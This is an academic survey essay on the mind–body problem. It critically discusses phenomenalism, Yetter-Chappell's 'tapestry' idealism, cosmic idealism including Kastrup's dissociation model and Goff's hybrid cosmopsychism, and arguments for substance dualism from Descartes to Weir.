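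Simon, in a review of *Sensorama*, calls the resulting picture "a wildly inelegant tangle". He also argues that phenomenalists lose ordinary mechanistic explanations. His example is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull and afterwards had trouble controlling his impulses. A physicalist or dualist can say that the rod damaged the part of his brain that regulated them. Simon asks how a phenomenalist could explain the change using only Gage's experience of a rod coming towards him and his later experiences of strong impulses.

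Pelczar's answer to this in *Defending Phenomenalism* (2019) depends on taking the possibilities to be potentials for experience. A wine glass has a potential to shatter because of how its atoms are arranged. A radon atom has about an even chance of decaying within four days, and as far as anyone knows, nothing further explains why. Potentials for experience are supposed to be like the radon atom's potential to decay, with no underlying basis. Pelczar asks us to imagine a dark world whose objects now and then light up for no reason. If we replace each flash with an experience of seeing something, then take away the objects and leave only the potentials, we have his picture of the actual world. A potential for dreaming of a gold brick is not a gold brick, because the dream doesn't cohere with the rest of the experiences that could occur.

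One potential can also explain another. Pelczar accepts that silt carried by the Mississippi built its delta, and adds only that the silt, the water and the delta are all potentials for experience, the earlier ones naturally bringing about the later ones. He can explain Gage's case in the same way: the rod and the brain are groups of potentials, the first group altered the second, and a basic law connects brains in that condition with strong impulses. Pelczar can therefore describe the events in the same order as the surgeon, which seems to me a sufficient reply to Simon about mechanism. This helps less with the tangle, because it explains today's table by yesterday's table but not why, on any given day, the potential for a view from above and the potential for a view from the door belong to the same table.

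Pelczar also claims an advantage on the hard problem. For Berkeley, a world with our trees and no experience is impossible, since trees are made of experiences. For Pelczar, a world could contain all our potentials with none of them realised. It would be physically identical to ours but without any experience, so he can accept that zombies are possible and still, he says, believe in only one kind of thing. But on his view, the physical world doesn't guarantee that anyone is conscious. Pelczar says only that experience is less surprising in a world of potentials for experience than in the dualist's world.

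In his later book, *Phenomenalism* (2022), Pelczar identifies a rock with a potential for the sort of experiences that people have when they see or touch one. Physicists describe objects as acting on one another, and not just on observers, so Pelczar matches that structure by letting potentials act on other potentials. Mørch doubts that this leaves him with only one kind of thing. Some philosophers who are not phenomenalists already think that fundamental physical properties are bare powers to affect other things. A world of potentials that mostly affect other potentials, and occasionally produce an experience, looks very much like their physical world with experience added.

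Pelczar replies that physicalists distinguish an atom's decay from its potential to decay without becoming dualists. But everyone agrees that the decay and the potential are both physical, while the dispute here is over whether a potential for experience is mental. Pelczar counts a thing as mental if it can be completely described in terms of experience plus neutral vocabulary such as "cause" and "potential". An electron that consisted only of powers, some of which eventually affected what people experience, might also pass that test, and a dualist would not want to call it mental. So I think Mørch is right, or at least that Pelczar's monism depends heavily on his definition of "mental". He also admits that, like a dualist, he is under pressure to deny that experiences have any effect on behaviour.

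### A world of experience from every angle

Riley reports that Pelczar proposes an ideal spacetime, modeled on the physical one and filled with enough merely possible observers to occupy every point of view on everything. Helen Yetter-Chappell makes the bolder claim that the experiences from all those points of view actually occur. She sets out this theory in *Idealism Without God* (2018) and develops it in a book, *The view from everywhere* (2025).

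She begins with the simplest reading of Berkeley, on which the unwatched cherry tree exists because God perceives it, and asks which of God's attributes the tree needs in order to exist. It needs only the sensory experience of its green leaves, rough bark and scent, so she removes everything else, including God's goodness, beliefs, desires and intentions. She compares what remains, a vast unity of consciousness with no will or opinions, to a tapestry, and identifies it with the physical world. Curiously, she keeps the sensations that Berkeley insisted God doesn't have, but this spares her from having to explain how an idea without sensory qualities could be a green tree.

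The tapestry contains the tree as it looks from the gate, from directly below and from every other position. It also contains the tree as it appears to a bat, an insect or someone whose colour vision is the reverse of ours. All these experiences actually exist, even those from places where no animal has ever been.

Yetter-Chappell thinks that three relations found in ordinary experience, on a much larger scale, turn a collection of sensations into a world. The first is what she calls the unity of consciousness. Someone who reads a page while the doorbell rings is conscious of the page and the sound together, not separately as two people might be. The second relation joins qualities into objects. Someone who looks at a tree experiences the green as belonging to the leaves and the brown as belonging to the trunk, and so experiences one object with parts rather than a list of colours and shapes.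 The third relation is spatial, since everything a person sees appears in a shared space, with the cup to the right of the laptop.

But the tapestry's scale may matter. An ice cream cone looks triangular from the side and circular from above, so the tapestry has to join a triangle and a circle as the shape of one thing, which no human experience does. Yetter-Chappell replies that looking triangular from here and circular from there is not a contradiction, and that we may fail to imagine an experience with both only because our imaginations are limited. That removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that the relation we know from our own experience could join the two shapes in this way.

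The laws of nature govern how the tapestry changes. Yetter-Chappell points out that physicists define energy roughly as a system's ability to do work, without saying what the system is made of, so it could be made of experience. She therefore expects to keep the laws that physicists find.

### Perception as overlap

Berkeley had God cause ideas in us, and nobody could explain how. Yetter-Chappell removes this causal step. When the gardener sees the blossom, the experience of pink-from-the-gate, which was already in the tapestry, becomes part of her mind as well, so her perception is part of the tree. Because perception involves no copy, this also removes the gap between our changing ideas and God's fixed original.

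The gardener's mind and the tapestry therefore overlap without merging. Her backache is unified with the blossom in her consciousness, and the blossom is unified with the far side of the Moon in the tapestry, but her backache isn't in the tapestry and she isn't conscious of the far side of the Moon. So on this view, two things can each be unified with a third without being unified with each other. Yetter-Chappell sees no reason to rule this out, but we have no clear case of it from our own lives, and it's hard to say what it would be like for one experience to belong to two minds.

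Hallucination is then easy to describe. If someone hallucinates a dagger in front of her computer screen, the screen is part of both her mind and the tapestry, while the dagger is part of her mind alone. The two experiences may feel exactly alike, but only experiences in the tapestry have to obey its laws, so hallucinations need not behave as regularly as perceptions do.

Yetter-Chappell argues that perceivers gain something from this contact. Patients with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, can guess accurately about objects they have no experience of seeing. Suppose one of them judged as quickly and reliably as a sighted person that there was a cup on the table. The sighted person would still seem to have something more, the cup itself in view. On Yetter-Chappell's theory they literally do, because aspects of the cup are parts of their mind. A physicalist can say that seeing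 is a relation to the cup, but not that the cup enters the mind in the way a pain does. How much this favours her theory depends on whether seeing really requires such close contact, and a physicalist will presumably say that it only feels that way.

### Why the views of the tree change together

Yetter-Chappell admits that her theory posits far more than physicalism does, since even a pencil contains endless sensory impressions. She borrows a reply from David Lewis, who defended his many possible worlds as more things of a familiar kind, not a new kind of thing.

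She takes another problem more seriously. When lightning strikes the cherry tree, the gardener sees it burn from the gate, a Martian would see it quite differently from above, and the experiences from both positions change in step. If each series of experiences has its own laws, there will be vastly more laws than physicists need, and it will be a mystery why the laws agree. Mørch similarly objects that laws coordinating experiences would have to be much more complicated than the laws of physics, because there are countless kinds of human experience but only about seventeen recognised kinds of fundamental particle.

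Yetter-Chappell's preferred answer is that the relations that unify the tapestry also keep its threads coordinated. Lifting one thread of a real tapestry moves the others too, without a separate force for each. In her example from experience, a single line through the middle of a blue circle divides both the blue and the circle. If the views of the tree are joined that closely, simple laws governing any one of them would be enough. If they aren't, she suggests higher-order laws that coordinate the others.

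The example of the circle is convincing because the blue and the circle are aspects of one view, and the blue fills the circle. It's much less clear that the view from the gate and the view from above are joined in this way. I can easily suppose that the first changes while the second doesn't, but I can't suppose that someone divides the blue without dividing the region it fills. Yetter-Chappell's reply therefore gives the unifying relations a power they don't obviously have in our own minds. This is a milder form of the explanatory objection to Mill, because her unifying relations might hold the possibilities together, while Mill had nothing that could.

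### Whether the tapestry needs a subject

Normally an experience is someone's experience, so it's natural to ask whose experiences make up the tapestry. Yetter-Chappell's book allows three answers:

- a robust mind has the experiences, and this mind is something in addition to them;
- a thin mind has them, since experiences need an experiencer, but it is nothing over and above the experiences themselves;
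- no mind has them, and experiences can exist without an experiencer.

She leans towards the thin mind but thinks that the rest of her theory is compatible with any of the three.

Theists have recently replied that the thin mind is unstable. They argue that something that experiences every point of view at once is a substantial subject, not just a way of talking about a bundle, and that something must account for its unity. The physical world can't, because the tapestry makes up the physical world. The laws of nature can't either, because they concern how things change, not what goes together at a single moment. Yetter-Chappell can hardly call the unity a brute fact when she has refused to accept a brute match between the different views of the tree. Theists conclude that there must be a global subject whose unity is basic.

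I don't find this persuasive. If the gardener's mind can be a bundle of experiences, as Hume thought, then making the bundle larger doesn't turn it into something more than a bundle. The overlap between the two doesn't help the theist either, since two committees can share a member without either being more than its members. Yetter-Chappell also hasn't ruled out basic facts altogether. She found a coincidence among countless separate laws intolerable, but a single basic relation of being experienced together is quite different. Physicalists often treat distance as basic in much the same way. And if the argument did succeed, she could move to the robust mind, which would be a global subject but would still not be God, because it would lack will and belief.

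The theist also argues from the pattern of the tapestry. The green of a leaf goes with the shape of that leaf, not with the bark of a tree three miles away. The theist says the laws might explain how one moment's pattern leads to the next, but not why the tapestry has the pattern it has at any given moment. If a single mind experienced everything in one act directed at a world, the pattern would come from the content of that act.

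Physicalists explain today's arrangement of matter by yesterday's arrangement and the laws. They can continue back to an initial arrangement, if there was one, which they take as given. Yetter-Chappell can explain today's pattern by yesterday's in the same way. If the initial pattern counts against her view, the initial arrangement counts equally against physicalism.

But she has to assume more than the physicalist does. Once a physicalist specifies where the tree's particles are, geometry and optics determine how the tree would look from the gate and from above. In the tapestry, the two views are separate ingredients, and the initial pattern has to contain both, already in agreement. So the comparison with physicalism works only if her unifying relations make the views agree, and she has left that claim largely undefended.

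A theist has an advantage here, because a God who understood geometry and wanted a coherent world would make the views match. But this explanation relies on the understanding and will that Yetter-Chappell removed, and it raises the question of why God wanted this world and not another. Someone who already believes in God has little reason to reject the explanation, and Yetter-Chappell grants in the book that theistic idealists can have all the benefits of her theory. For anyone else, the choice is between an unexplained match and a mind with purposes whose existence is also unexplained, and it isn't obvious that the second is the smaller assumption.

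Except for what she perceives, the gardener's mind is not part of the tapestry. Yetter-Chappell (2018) takes human minds for granted, and Chalmers reads her as holding that they are fundamental along with the cosmic experience. On that reading, the gardener's backache, moods and dreams are further basic ingredients of the world. An idealist who wanted only one foundation would have to fit the gardener's whole mind into a single universal one.

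## Idealism with one universal mind

Cosmic idealism is the view that the experience of one mind, perhaps the universe's own, grounds everything. An idealist could instead build the gardener's mind out of the minds of the smallest physical things, such as quarks and photons, a view Chalmers calls micro-idealism. Both views rely, as Robinson does, on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's point that physicists describe what mass and charge do but not what they are. If experience is what attracts and resists, it isn't an extra ingredient alongside matter, and it can have effects wherever matter does.

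### Why one large mind looks better than many small ones

Micro-idealism is a simple view, since all the basic properties are of one kind and nobody has to explain how a mind acts on something non-mental. Yet Chalmers knows of no philosopher who is committed to it.

Some of the problems for micro-idealism come from physics. Entangled particles have properties that belong to the whole system and not to any one particle, and entanglement may extend to the entire universe. Physicists also often treat particles as ripples in fields that fill all of space. If the basic physical properties belong to the universe as a whole, there are no particle-sized subjects to have the tiny experiences that micro-idealism posits. The distance between two quarks is also hard for micro-idealism to explain, because it would have to be an experiential relation between two separate minds. Such relations are easier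 to find within one mind, where a cup can appear to the right of a laptop.

The worst difficulty is the combination problem, the question of how large numbers of tiny minds could combine into one human mind. In *The Universe in Consciousness*, Bernardo Kastrup (2018) adopts an argument from Sam Coleman. Suppose one tiny subject sees only blue, another sees only red, and they combine into a subject who sees purple. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms still exist inside a water molecule, but neither original point of view still exists, because nobody now sees only blue or only red.

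In *How Exactly Does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, the panpsychist Philip Goff describes a new kind of zombie, a body in which every particle has its own tiny experience but the body as a whole has none. Such a zombie seems conceivable. He also observes that if the brain states behind a pain, an itch and a buzzing sound happened to lie in a circle, the person would not feel anything circular. So even if tiny experiences could belong to one person, their arrangement in the brain would not explain how that person's experience is organised.

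A cosmic idealist starts with a mind that is already unified. Chalmers thinks cosmic idealism is the most promising version of idealism and about as promising as any form of panpsychism, though he adds that no position on the mind–body problem is plausible.

It is hard to say what such a mind would be like. If its experiences only mirror physics, it does little or no reasoning or valuing, and Chalmers wonders why a cosmic mind should be so austere. A cosmic idealist could give it richer thoughts, but these would add structure to the world that physicists have no reason to believe in. Kastrup (2017), in *On the Plausibility of Idealism*, responds to the worry that thoughts are too unruly to make up a world governed by laws. He says human thoughts are unstable because they evolved under natural selection, which the universal mind did not. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects the universe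 to think like a person, but it also leaves less content in the claim that the universe has a mind.

### The constitution problem

The cosmic idealist still has to get from the one mind to the gardener's. Chalmers calls this the constitution problem and divides it into three:

- subjects: how one cosmic subject could make up separate subjects, such as the gardener and her neighbour;
- qualities: how whatever the universe experiences could make up the look of red or the ache in her back;
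- structure: how cosmic experience, which must be as detailed as physics, could make up her much simpler experience of a tree.

Structure may be the easiest of these. Goff points out that the organisation of human experience seems to match large-scale patterns of information in the brain, not the movements of individual molecules. The part of cosmic experience located in the gardener's head might contain the right pattern if we ignore most of the detail. But that wouldn't explain why there is a second subject, the gardener, who experiences only that pattern.

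There is an argument that no such explanation is possible. In Chalmers's presentation it runs roughly like this:

1. One can conceive of the cosmic subject, with all its experiences, existing without any other subject.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is possible, the cosmic subject and its experiences do not ground the existence of human subjects.
4. So cosmic idealism is false.

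A defender of the first step could say that any subject is conceivable without any other, or just that this seems clear in the case of the universe. The rest of the argument has the same form as the zombie argument, so the many idealists who rejected physicalism because zombies are conceivable can't easily deny here that what is conceivable is possible. They could use the physicalist's example of water to argue that the gardener and the cosmic mind are one thing under two concepts, but then they have to accept that she is the cosmic mind.

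### If everyone is the same mind

Chalmers calls this reply identity cosmopsychism. Its supporters hold that the cosmic subject is the only subject. On this view the gardener and the universe's mind are the same thing, so nobody can subtract the gardener and leave the universe's mind in place.

But the neighbour is also identical to the cosmic mind, so the gardener is identical to her neighbour. If they are one subject, each has all of the other's experiences. The neighbour is now suffering from the gardener's backache, she is tasting his coffee, and both are having every other experience in the universe. This seems plainly false. A supporter can't avoid this conclusion by saying that the neighbour is merely part of the cosmic mind, since that gives up the identity and brings back the argument about conceivability.

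The remaining option is to explain why it seems false. Chalmers suggests that the cosmic mind might be fragmented into several modes, each without access to the others. It would have the backache in the gardener's mode but be unable to notice or report it in the neighbour's. He compares this with Ned Block's claim that people experience more than they can access. Viewers who see a grid of letters for an instant often say they saw all the letters but can name only a few.

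But those viewers at least believe that they saw the other letters, while the neighbour has no idea that the backache exists. Chalmers accepts that the view implies a massive failure of introspection. This is uncomfortable for anyone who takes consciousness to be real, because introspection was the main reason for thinking that pain needs explaining. An identity theorist can reply that introspection is reliable about the experiences it detects but misses most of the others. This reply preserves the gardener's knowledge that she is in pain, but not the neighbour's equally confident belief that he isn't. Someone who doubts that experience is real will ask why introspection should be so much better at detecting the presence of an experience than its absence.

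### Kastrup's dissociated minds

Kastrup has worked out the idea of fragmentation in the most detail. He holds that only cosmic consciousness exists, and that experiences are its activity, as a dance is the activity of a dancer. In his view, living things are "dissociated alters of cosmic consciousness, surrounded by its thoughts", and the inanimate world is how those thoughts look to the alters.

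The terms "dissociation" and "alter" come from psychiatry. In dissociative identity disorder, a person seems to have several personalities, or alters, which may take turns controlling the body. Mental contents normally evoke one another, as when a smell brings back a memory and the memory prompts a thought. Kastrup draws the contents as points and the associations as lines between them. In an ordinary mind, every point can be reached from every other by following lines. Dissociation removes some of the lines, which cuts off a group of points, the alter, from the rest.

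Kastrup compares an alter to database entries that have no index, so nobody can look them up even though they are still there. In the same way, the gardener can't find her neighbour's thoughts by shifting her attention, though she and her neighbour belong to one consciousness.

Contents on either side of the boundary can still influence each other. Kastrup says that when thoughts of the cosmic mind act on the gardener's boundary from outside, she experiences colours, sounds and textures. These don't resemble the thoughts that cause them, just as a blue icon on a computer screen doesn't resemble the file it stands for. They are compact signs that helped her ancestors survive. On this view, the garden wall still exists when nobody looks at it, because the thoughts behind it continue. Her neighbour sees the same wall because the same thoughts surround him.

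For Kastrup, bodies are the outward appearance of alters. He argues that the boundary between objects such as a mug and its handle is a matter of convenience, but the boundary of a body is not. The gardener feels what touches her skin and can move her arm just by intending to, but she cannot feel what touches her chair or move it that way. He thinks metabolism marks where dissociation occurs, so he counts every organism as an alter, including the cherry tree. The gardener's brain activity goes with her experience because it is what her experience looks like from the other side of the boundary. This is much like Berkeley's account of the brain, but it doesn't need God to add a law for each correlation.

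### What the clinical evidence shows

Many people are conscious at the same time, so Kastrup's account requires alters that are conscious at the same time as one another. He cites Morton Prince's study of a patient known as Miss Beauchamp, who had an alter that reportedly remained active when it was not in control. He also cites the philosopher Stephen Braude, who describes alters competing for control of the body and playing tricks on one another. This is Kastrup's most relevant evidence, but it depends on what patients say and do, and an alter who reports having been conscious all along could have formed that belief afterwards.

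A German case from 2015 looks more impressive. Some of the patient's alters said they were blind and others could see. As Kastrup reports it, electrical recordings showed that the brain activity normally associated with sight was missing when a blind alter was in control, although the patient's eyes were open, and returned when a sighted alter took over. This is good evidence that dissociation can affect vision. But Kastrup's theory requires one alter to go on seeing while another is unaware of it, just as the neighbour goes on seeing things that the gardener has no access to. If the patient's visual activity had stopped, the natural conclusion is that no alter was seeing at the time, and so the experience was lost rather than hidden.

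Kastrup also describes a 2014 study that found clear differences between brain scans of patients and those of actors simulating the disorder, which counts against the suspicion that the patients were pretending. He infers that dissociation has a recognisable appearance from outside, and that living bodies could be the appearance of dissociation in the cosmic mind. But the scans show only that the two groups' brain activity differed, which is far from showing that a whole body is what a divided mind looks like.

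Even if alters are conscious at the same time, it isn't clear how many subjects there are. Chalmers notes that philosophers disagree about whether a patient with alters is one fragmented subject or several. Kastrup wrote in 2018 that "different alters are different subjects", though he also called their separation an illusion. In his 2020 essay *The irony of Philip Goff's arguments*, he wrote that there was "only one subject all along".

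This view has trouble whether the gardener and her neighbour are different subjects or the same one. If they are different subjects, breaking the associations between their thoughts doesn't obviously explain why. A single person can have two thoughts that never evoke each other and still be conscious of both, and an unindexed entry in a database doesn't acquire a point of view. If they are one subject, then that subject has the gardener's backache and, as the neighbour, seems not to have it. If their separateness is an illusion, it is unclear how one subject could be under so many incompatible illusions at once, unless lack of access is enough to explain them.

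### Goff and Kastrup on what needs explaining

Chalmers finds the fragmentation view coherent and worth taking seriously, but he sees many differences between the universe and a patient with dissociative identity disorder. In particular, it isn't clear what in the universe could correspond to the cognitive processes that become separated in a person. The patient's alters also share a brain that could already support memories and beliefs. Whatever divides them may depend on that brain, but for Kastrup the brain is only the appearance of a division that has already taken place.

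Goff objected in a 2020 exchange that Kastrup had not explained how dissociation works. Kastrup had criticised panpsychists for failing to explain how small minds combine, and Goff thought that criticism had no force while Kastrup's own account had the same gap. Kastrup replied that the purpose of explaining a supposed process is to judge whether it could really happen. He argued that we already know dissociation happens, whereas nobody has met two people who merged into one mind. He admits that his model of dissociation is probably incomplete and that completing it may require a better theory of time.

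This reply goes beyond what psychiatrists observe, which is a person whose reports, memories and behaviour divide into groups. The claim that one conscious subject has become many, or seems from the inside to have become many, is an interpretation of those observations. Kastrup tells physicalists that a correlation between brain activity and experience doesn't show that matter produces consciousness, and that they must explain how it could. By the same standard, he must explain how dividing a mind could produce separate points of view. He does have an advantage over the micro-idealist, because there is some evidence that minds divide and none that they combine.

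Goff's other objection is to Kastrup's claim that we evolved to perceive the cosmic mind's thoughts as colours and flavours because it was useful. Goff compared this to the physicalist claim that consciousness evolved because it was useful, which doesn't explain how a brain could produce it. In *Further reply to Philip Goff* (2020), Kastrup calls the comparison nonsensical. He argues that the hard problem is to get qualities from quantities such as mass and charge, while he only has to get some qualities from others. This happens all the time, as when fear leads to pessimistic thoughts. He thinks one could in principle deduce pleasant warmth and white hues from something like peaceful feelings of kindness.

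He is right that this is not the hard problem, since he starts with experience. But the deduction is doubtful. Suppose a version of Mary has had every thought and feeling a person can have but has never seen a colour. It seems she could not work out what white looks like from her kindness or her fear. She might learn that such feelings regularly cause experiences of white, but a dualist expects to learn the same kind of thing about brain states and experiences.

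### Other ways to get many minds from one

Goff, who has his own theory of a conscious universe, calls himself a panpsychist. In *A conscious universe* (2020), he argues that panpsychists take the physical world to be fundamental, while idealists posit something beneath it. Kastrup (2020) replies in *The universal mind* that if physical properties are forms of consciousness, as Goff says, then only consciousness is fundamental and Goff is an idealist too. Under the definition used here, Goff's theory is idealist only if all of the universe's basic properties are mental. An earlier version of his theory also gave the universe unknown non-mental properties, to explain how it could contain other subjects, so Chalmers counts that version as a kind of property dualism.

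The later theory, which Goff calls hybrid cosmopsychism, relies on basic laws. When part of the universe meets certain conditions, one law brings a new subject into existence there. Another law transfers to that subject a simplified selection of the experiences the universe was having there, and the universe gets them back when the subject ceases to exist. Goff illustrates the idea of transfer with an imaginary witch who passes her headaches on to passers-by, so that the very same pain leaves her mind and enters theirs. Scientists would have to discover the conditions for a new subject, but as an illustration, Goff supposes that one arises wherever a system integrates more information than any of its parts or any larger whole that contains it.

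The conceivability argument doesn't work against this theory, because nobody can conceive of the universe with those laws and conditions but without the new subjects. Physics is also unchanged, since the same experiences have the same effects after they change owners. But it's doubtful that a pain can change owners. Many people would say that the passer-by gets a new headache, however similar to the witch's. And the laws simply state that new subjects appear. Kastrup complains that Goff makes a problem disappear by declaring its solution basic. That is fair, though a basic law at least makes the assumption explicit. Goff accepts that the new subjects are also fundamental, so the theory lacks the single foundation that the cosmic idealist wanted.

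Miri Albahari raises a different problem. If the universe has all our thoughts, and the gardener believes it will rain while her neighbour believes it won't, then the universe holds contradictory beliefs. Goff avoids this because his universe has only the raw experience from which human thoughts are extracted, not the thoughts themselves. Kastrup could reply that the alters of a patient with dissociative identity disorder can also disagree.

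Albahari's own solution is to remove the cosmic subject. Drawing on the Advaita school of Hindu thought, she holds that consciousness at the most basic level belongs to nobody, so she doesn't have to explain how one subject could make up others. Chalmers is not sure he can make sense of experience without a subject. He also points out that our experiences would still come in separate bundles, so she would have to explain how a cosmic bundle could make up the gardener's. Wager (2020), in *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism*, likewise argues that her view faces problems as large as those it avoids.

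### Whether the hard problem has gone

Kastrup says the hard problem doesn't arise for him. He is right about the problem in its original form, because a cosmic idealist's world contains no processes without experience.

Even a complete description of the cosmic mind, including every pain in it and every thought that fails to evoke another, would seem to leave open why there is someone who feels the pin in her finger and nothing of her neighbour's day. This question has the same form as the hard problem, but it is narrower, because it takes the existence of pain for granted and asks only why the pain belongs to one person and not another. It is easier in one respect, since both the starting point and the thing to be explained are experiences. It may be no easier in the respect that matters most to the conceivability argument, since one mind's experiences don't seem to require a second mind.

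One answer is that the gardener just is the cosmic mind, but this identity seems false, much like the identity some physicalists assert between pain and brain states. Another is to add laws that create subjects, but then individual subjects are no longer derived from the cosmic mind, just as consciousness is not derived from the physical in dualism. Cosmic idealism therefore posits fewer kinds of thing, but it doesn't clearly leave fewer connections unexplained. And if the boundary between the gardener and her neighbour is basic anyway, it may be simpler to start with two separate minds and give each a body.

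## Substance dualism

Substance dualists hold that each person has, or is, a non-physical thing distinct from her body. The gardener has or is one such thing and her neighbour another, so substance dualists don't need to explain how one universal mind could make up both. Most dualists in history held some version of this view. Around the 1970s philosophers began to distinguish it from property dualism, the view that experiences are non-physical properties that a brain might have. Since then many philosophers have thought that only property dualism deserves serious attention. Several recent writers disagree, and some argue that anyone who believes in non-physical experiences should also believe in non-physical things.

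### What a substance is

A substance in this debate is a thing, not a material such as clay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dualism distinguishes two traditional definitions. On the first, a substance is something that can exist by itself. A cup is a substance, but a crack in it is not, because a crack cannot exist unless something is cracked. On the second, a substance is a single thing that lasts through time, as opposed to a bundle of passing states.

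Plato and Descartes thought that the soul was a substance in both senses, a lasting subject and something that could exist on its own, but one can accept either without the other. Martine Nida-Rümelin believes in a single, non-physical subject of experience without claiming that it could exist on its own, so she calls her view "subject-body dualism". Many Buddhist philosophers have believed in rebirth after the body dies while regarding the self as a succession of fleeting events. An argument for a lasting subject therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone could survive death.

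Dualists also disagree about whether the gardener is a soul or merely has one. Zimmerman (2005), in *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*, distinguishes pure dualists, who say she is a soul, from composite dualists, who say she consists of a soul and a body. A composite dualist can agree that she literally weighs sixty kilos. But Eric Olson objects that if her soul does the thinking, then either she thinks only in the sense that she has a soul that thinks, or there are two thinkers in her chair and neither can tell which one it is. E. J. Lowe held instead that the person and the body are two substances, but that the person is not purely mental.

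### Descartes's argument

Descartes gave his main argument in the last part of *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). By then he has satisfied himself that he exists as a thing that thinks, which for him includes feeling and sensing, and that God exists. In his own first person, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. God can bring about whatever I clearly and distinctly conceive, exactly as I conceive it.
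2. So if I can clearly and distinctly conceive one thing apart from another, God could make the one exist without the other.
3. If one thing could exist without another, they are two things.
4. I clearly and distinctly conceive of myself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and of my body as a thing that takes up space and does not think.
5. So I am distinct from my body and could exist without it.

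The argument does not depend heavily on God. Descartes remarks that it makes no difference what power would separate mind and body, so a modern dualist can replace the first two steps with the claim that whatever is conceivable is metaphysically possible. The zombie argument relies on the same claim, but there we conceive of a body without experience, which shows at most that experience is something over and above the body. Descartes conceives of a mind without a body, and so concludes that the mind is a thing that could exist alone.

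The theologian Antoine Arnauld wrote objections before the book came out, concentrating on step 4. Someone can know for certain that a triangle drawn in a semicircle has a right angle, and still doubt or deny that the square on its longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two. If Descartes's reasoning were sound, this person could conclude that God might make a right-angled triangle that breaks Pythagoras's theorem. God could not, because the theorem follows from the triangle's nature whether or not the person knows it. Similarly, taking up space might belong to Descartes's nature even though he can think of himself without thinking of it. Arnauld suggested that Descartes might be like a geometer who thinks of a line as length without breadth, although nothing in the world has length alone.

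Descartes, in *Objections III and IV, and Replies*, answers that Arnauld asks for too much knowledge. Adequate knowledge of a thing would include all its properties, and only God could be sure of having that. Descartes claims only complete knowledge, which means understanding the mind well enough to recognise it as something that can exist by itself. He adds that the triangle is a poor comparison, for three reasons. Minds and bodies are things, but a ratio between squares is not. We can understand the mind and the body each without the other, but although the student can understand the right angle without the theorem, nobody can clearly understand the theorem without the right angle. Finally, nobody can clearly understand a right-angled triangle while denying the theorem, whereas Descartes thinks he can deny every bodily attribute of himself and still clearly understand what remains.

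This last point matters most, but it doesn't quite answer Arnauld. The student who denies the theorem is confused without noticing it, and Descartes needs a way to know that he isn't confused too. Knowing that the mind could exist without the body would help, but that is what he set out to prove.

Dualists have a better argument about pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain, which leaves little room for a hidden nature that we might have overlooked. This is harder to say about oneself. The word "I" seems to pick out whatever is doing the thinking, as "here" picks out wherever the speaker is, even if the speaker doesn't know what sort of thing that is. The gardener might be able to conceive of herself without a brain only because she can use "I" without knowing whether she is one.

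### Modern arguments for a soul

Ralph Weir (2023) avoids this difficulty by arguing from experience rather than from "I". He argues that the reasons people give for property dualism lead to non-physical substances. The gardener's present experience of blossom and backache could, it seems, occur with no garden and no brain, as part of a perfect delusion. A property dualist who infers from the conceivability of zombies that they are possible should also infer that this is possible. In that case her experience could exist without anything physical, and whatever can exist by itself is a substance.

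Mørch mentions two replies. One is that an experience might exist without a bearer, as a free-floating instance of a property. This seems to concede Weir's point, since anything that floats free is already a substance on his definition. The other is that minds without bodies are possible in principle but ruled out by the actual laws of nature. That doesn't answer Weir either, because he claims only that the mind could exist alone, not that it ever will. A better reply for the property dualist is that the delusion shows only that an experience exactly like the gardener's could occur without a brain. That experience might not be the very one she is having.

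Other arguments concern the subject that has the experiences. The argument from unity runs roughly as follows:

1. The gardener sees the blossom, hears the leaves and feels her backache all at once, in one consciousness.
2. Experiences can be together in this way only if a single subject, distinct from them, has them all.
3. Such a subject has no parts.
4. A brain, or any other complex physical thing, has parts.
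5. So the subject is not a complex physical thing.

The usual reason for the third step is that if one part of her saw the blossom and another heard the leaves, neither part would be aware of both. This isn't conclusive, because an orchestra can play a chord that no single member plays. But physicalists still have to explain how a system of many parts could produce a single awareness.

Most critics, including many dualists, reject the second step. Followers of Hume say that a mind is a bundle of experiences united by a basic relation of being experienced together. Lowe argues that this gets the order backwards. If minds were bundles, he says, we could identify an experience before we knew whose it was, as we can identify bricks before anyone builds a house. But if the gardener and her neighbour have exactly similar backaches, what distinguishes her ache from the other seems to be that it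 is hers. A defender of bundles can agree that the ache has to be hers and add that "hers" means belonging to a particular bundle.

In *The Substance of Consciousness* (2023), Brandon Rickabaugh and J. P. Moreland also argue for substance dualism from the unity of conscious beings. They define the view broadly enough to include some followers of Thomas Aquinas, for whom the soul is the form that organises the living body. But it is doubtful that a soul without parts explains unity better than a basic relation does. Dualists still have to say how such a soul can have several experiences at once. If minds have no parts, it is also surprising that dissociation can divide a patient's memories and reports as much as it does.

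Richard Swinburne and Geoffrey Madell rely on the idea that personal identity is all or nothing. Swinburne imagines surgeons putting each half of a brain into a different body. Both of the resulting people might remember the original person's life. He thinks we could know where every atom went and still not know which of the two, if either, was the original person. He concludes that there is a further fact, which concerns the soul.

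Madell's argument concerns how things could have differed in their origins. A particular table could probably have been made with 5 per cent different wood, but surely not from ice. In some cases between these, there is no right answer about whether it would have been the same table, because there is nothing to know beyond how much material overlaps. The same is true of bodies, since a woman's body could have grown from a sperm with a few different molecules, or many. But when she asks whether she would then have existed, "85 per cent" makes no sense as an answer. Her life could have been 85 per cent similar, but a person seems either to exist or not. If there is always a fact about whether she would have existed, and often none about whether her body would have, she is not her body.

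Critics such as Derek Parfit deny that there must be such a fact, and they can explain why there seems to be one. We usually consider the question by imagining a life from the inside, and we always imagine it as fully ours, so we never consider a life that is only partly ours. This doesn't show that Madell is wrong, but it makes the strength of the intuition weaker evidence for his view.

### What a soul does for the hard problem

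A substance dualist can say that the hard problem comes from looking for experience in the brain, when it belongs to the soul. Brains have structure and function, which don't imply that anyone feels anything. A soul has experiences by nature, so asking why it has them is a bit like asking why a triangle has sides. On this view, a zombie is a body without a soul.

Substance dualism answers the hard problem only if the soul's nature is wholly mental. If souls were made of an immaterial stuff with its own structure, we could ask why that stuff should be conscious, and the question would be no easier than the one about neurons. Descartes avoids this problem by making thought the whole nature of the mind, though this commits him to saying that the mind always thinks. John Foster, who defended both an immaterial self and idealism, objected that even Descartes was trying to say what the self is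 made of, as if it were a kind of body. Foster thought that each of us knows what a self is by being aware of being one, and that no further analysis is possible.

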